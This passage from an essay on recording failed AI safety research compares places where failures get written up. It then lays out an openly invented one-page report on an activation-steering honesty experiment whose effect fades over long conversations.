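| Workshops | Failures that fit into a few pages | Authors or their employers | Fellows miss the deadline or can't afford to attend |
| Shallow Review | Public critiques and dropped directions | Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder | Compilers never hear about private failures |
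| Personal posts | Whatever the researcher chooses | The researcher, in unpaid time | Newcomers don't know whose posts to search for |
| Closing reports | Every project in a cohort | The program and its fellows | Fellows write vaguely to protect themselves |

Closing reports look like the best option for fellows' own failures, because program staff know about every project and can ask for the report while people still remember the details. Mentors could fill in the same form for their old projects.

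### What one page could contain

The invented mentor could fit the honesty experiment on a single page. The details below are invented too.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Search terms | Steering vector, activation steering, honesty, long conversations, negative result |
| Claim | Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations makes it more honest throughout a conversation. |
| Setup | Open model with 9 billion parameters; 300 conversations of 20 turns each. The vector was the average activations for honest answers minus the average for dishonest ones, at one middle layer. Another model graded the answers. |
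| Result | In the first three turns, honest answers rose from 60% to 80%. By turn 20, the figure was 61% with the vector and 60% without it. |
| Could the test have detected success? | Yes. A model already known to be more honest scored 82% at turn 20. |
| Effort | One person for two months and $5,000 of computing. Three vector strengths, one layer. |
| Reason for stopping | Stronger vectors made the text incoherent. The cause of the fading is unknown. |
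| Retest if | Someone can adjust the vector during a conversation, or a new model's activations change less as conversations get longer. Better general ability is not enough. |
| Contact and code | A name, an email address and a public link. |

Several entries go beyond the four parts that ICBINB asked for. The mentor can still write the page without knowing why the method failed, because they can say why the project stopped. The effort entry shows that nobody tried other layers, and the result from the more honest model suggests that the test didn't cause the failure. Because the claim covers only a fixed vector, readers are less likely to conclude that steering never works.

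A fellow who found this page could spend a day or two reproducing the drop by turn 20, then use the rest of the program to test a vector that changes during the conversation. If the old and new results didn't match, the fellow could write to the mentor before continuing.

A laboratory might have to remove the model's name and most of the setup from its record of a failed project. Outsiders would then have much less reason to trust the result, but a newcomer could still use the claim, the reason for stopping and the conditions for a retest to work out what to ask about.
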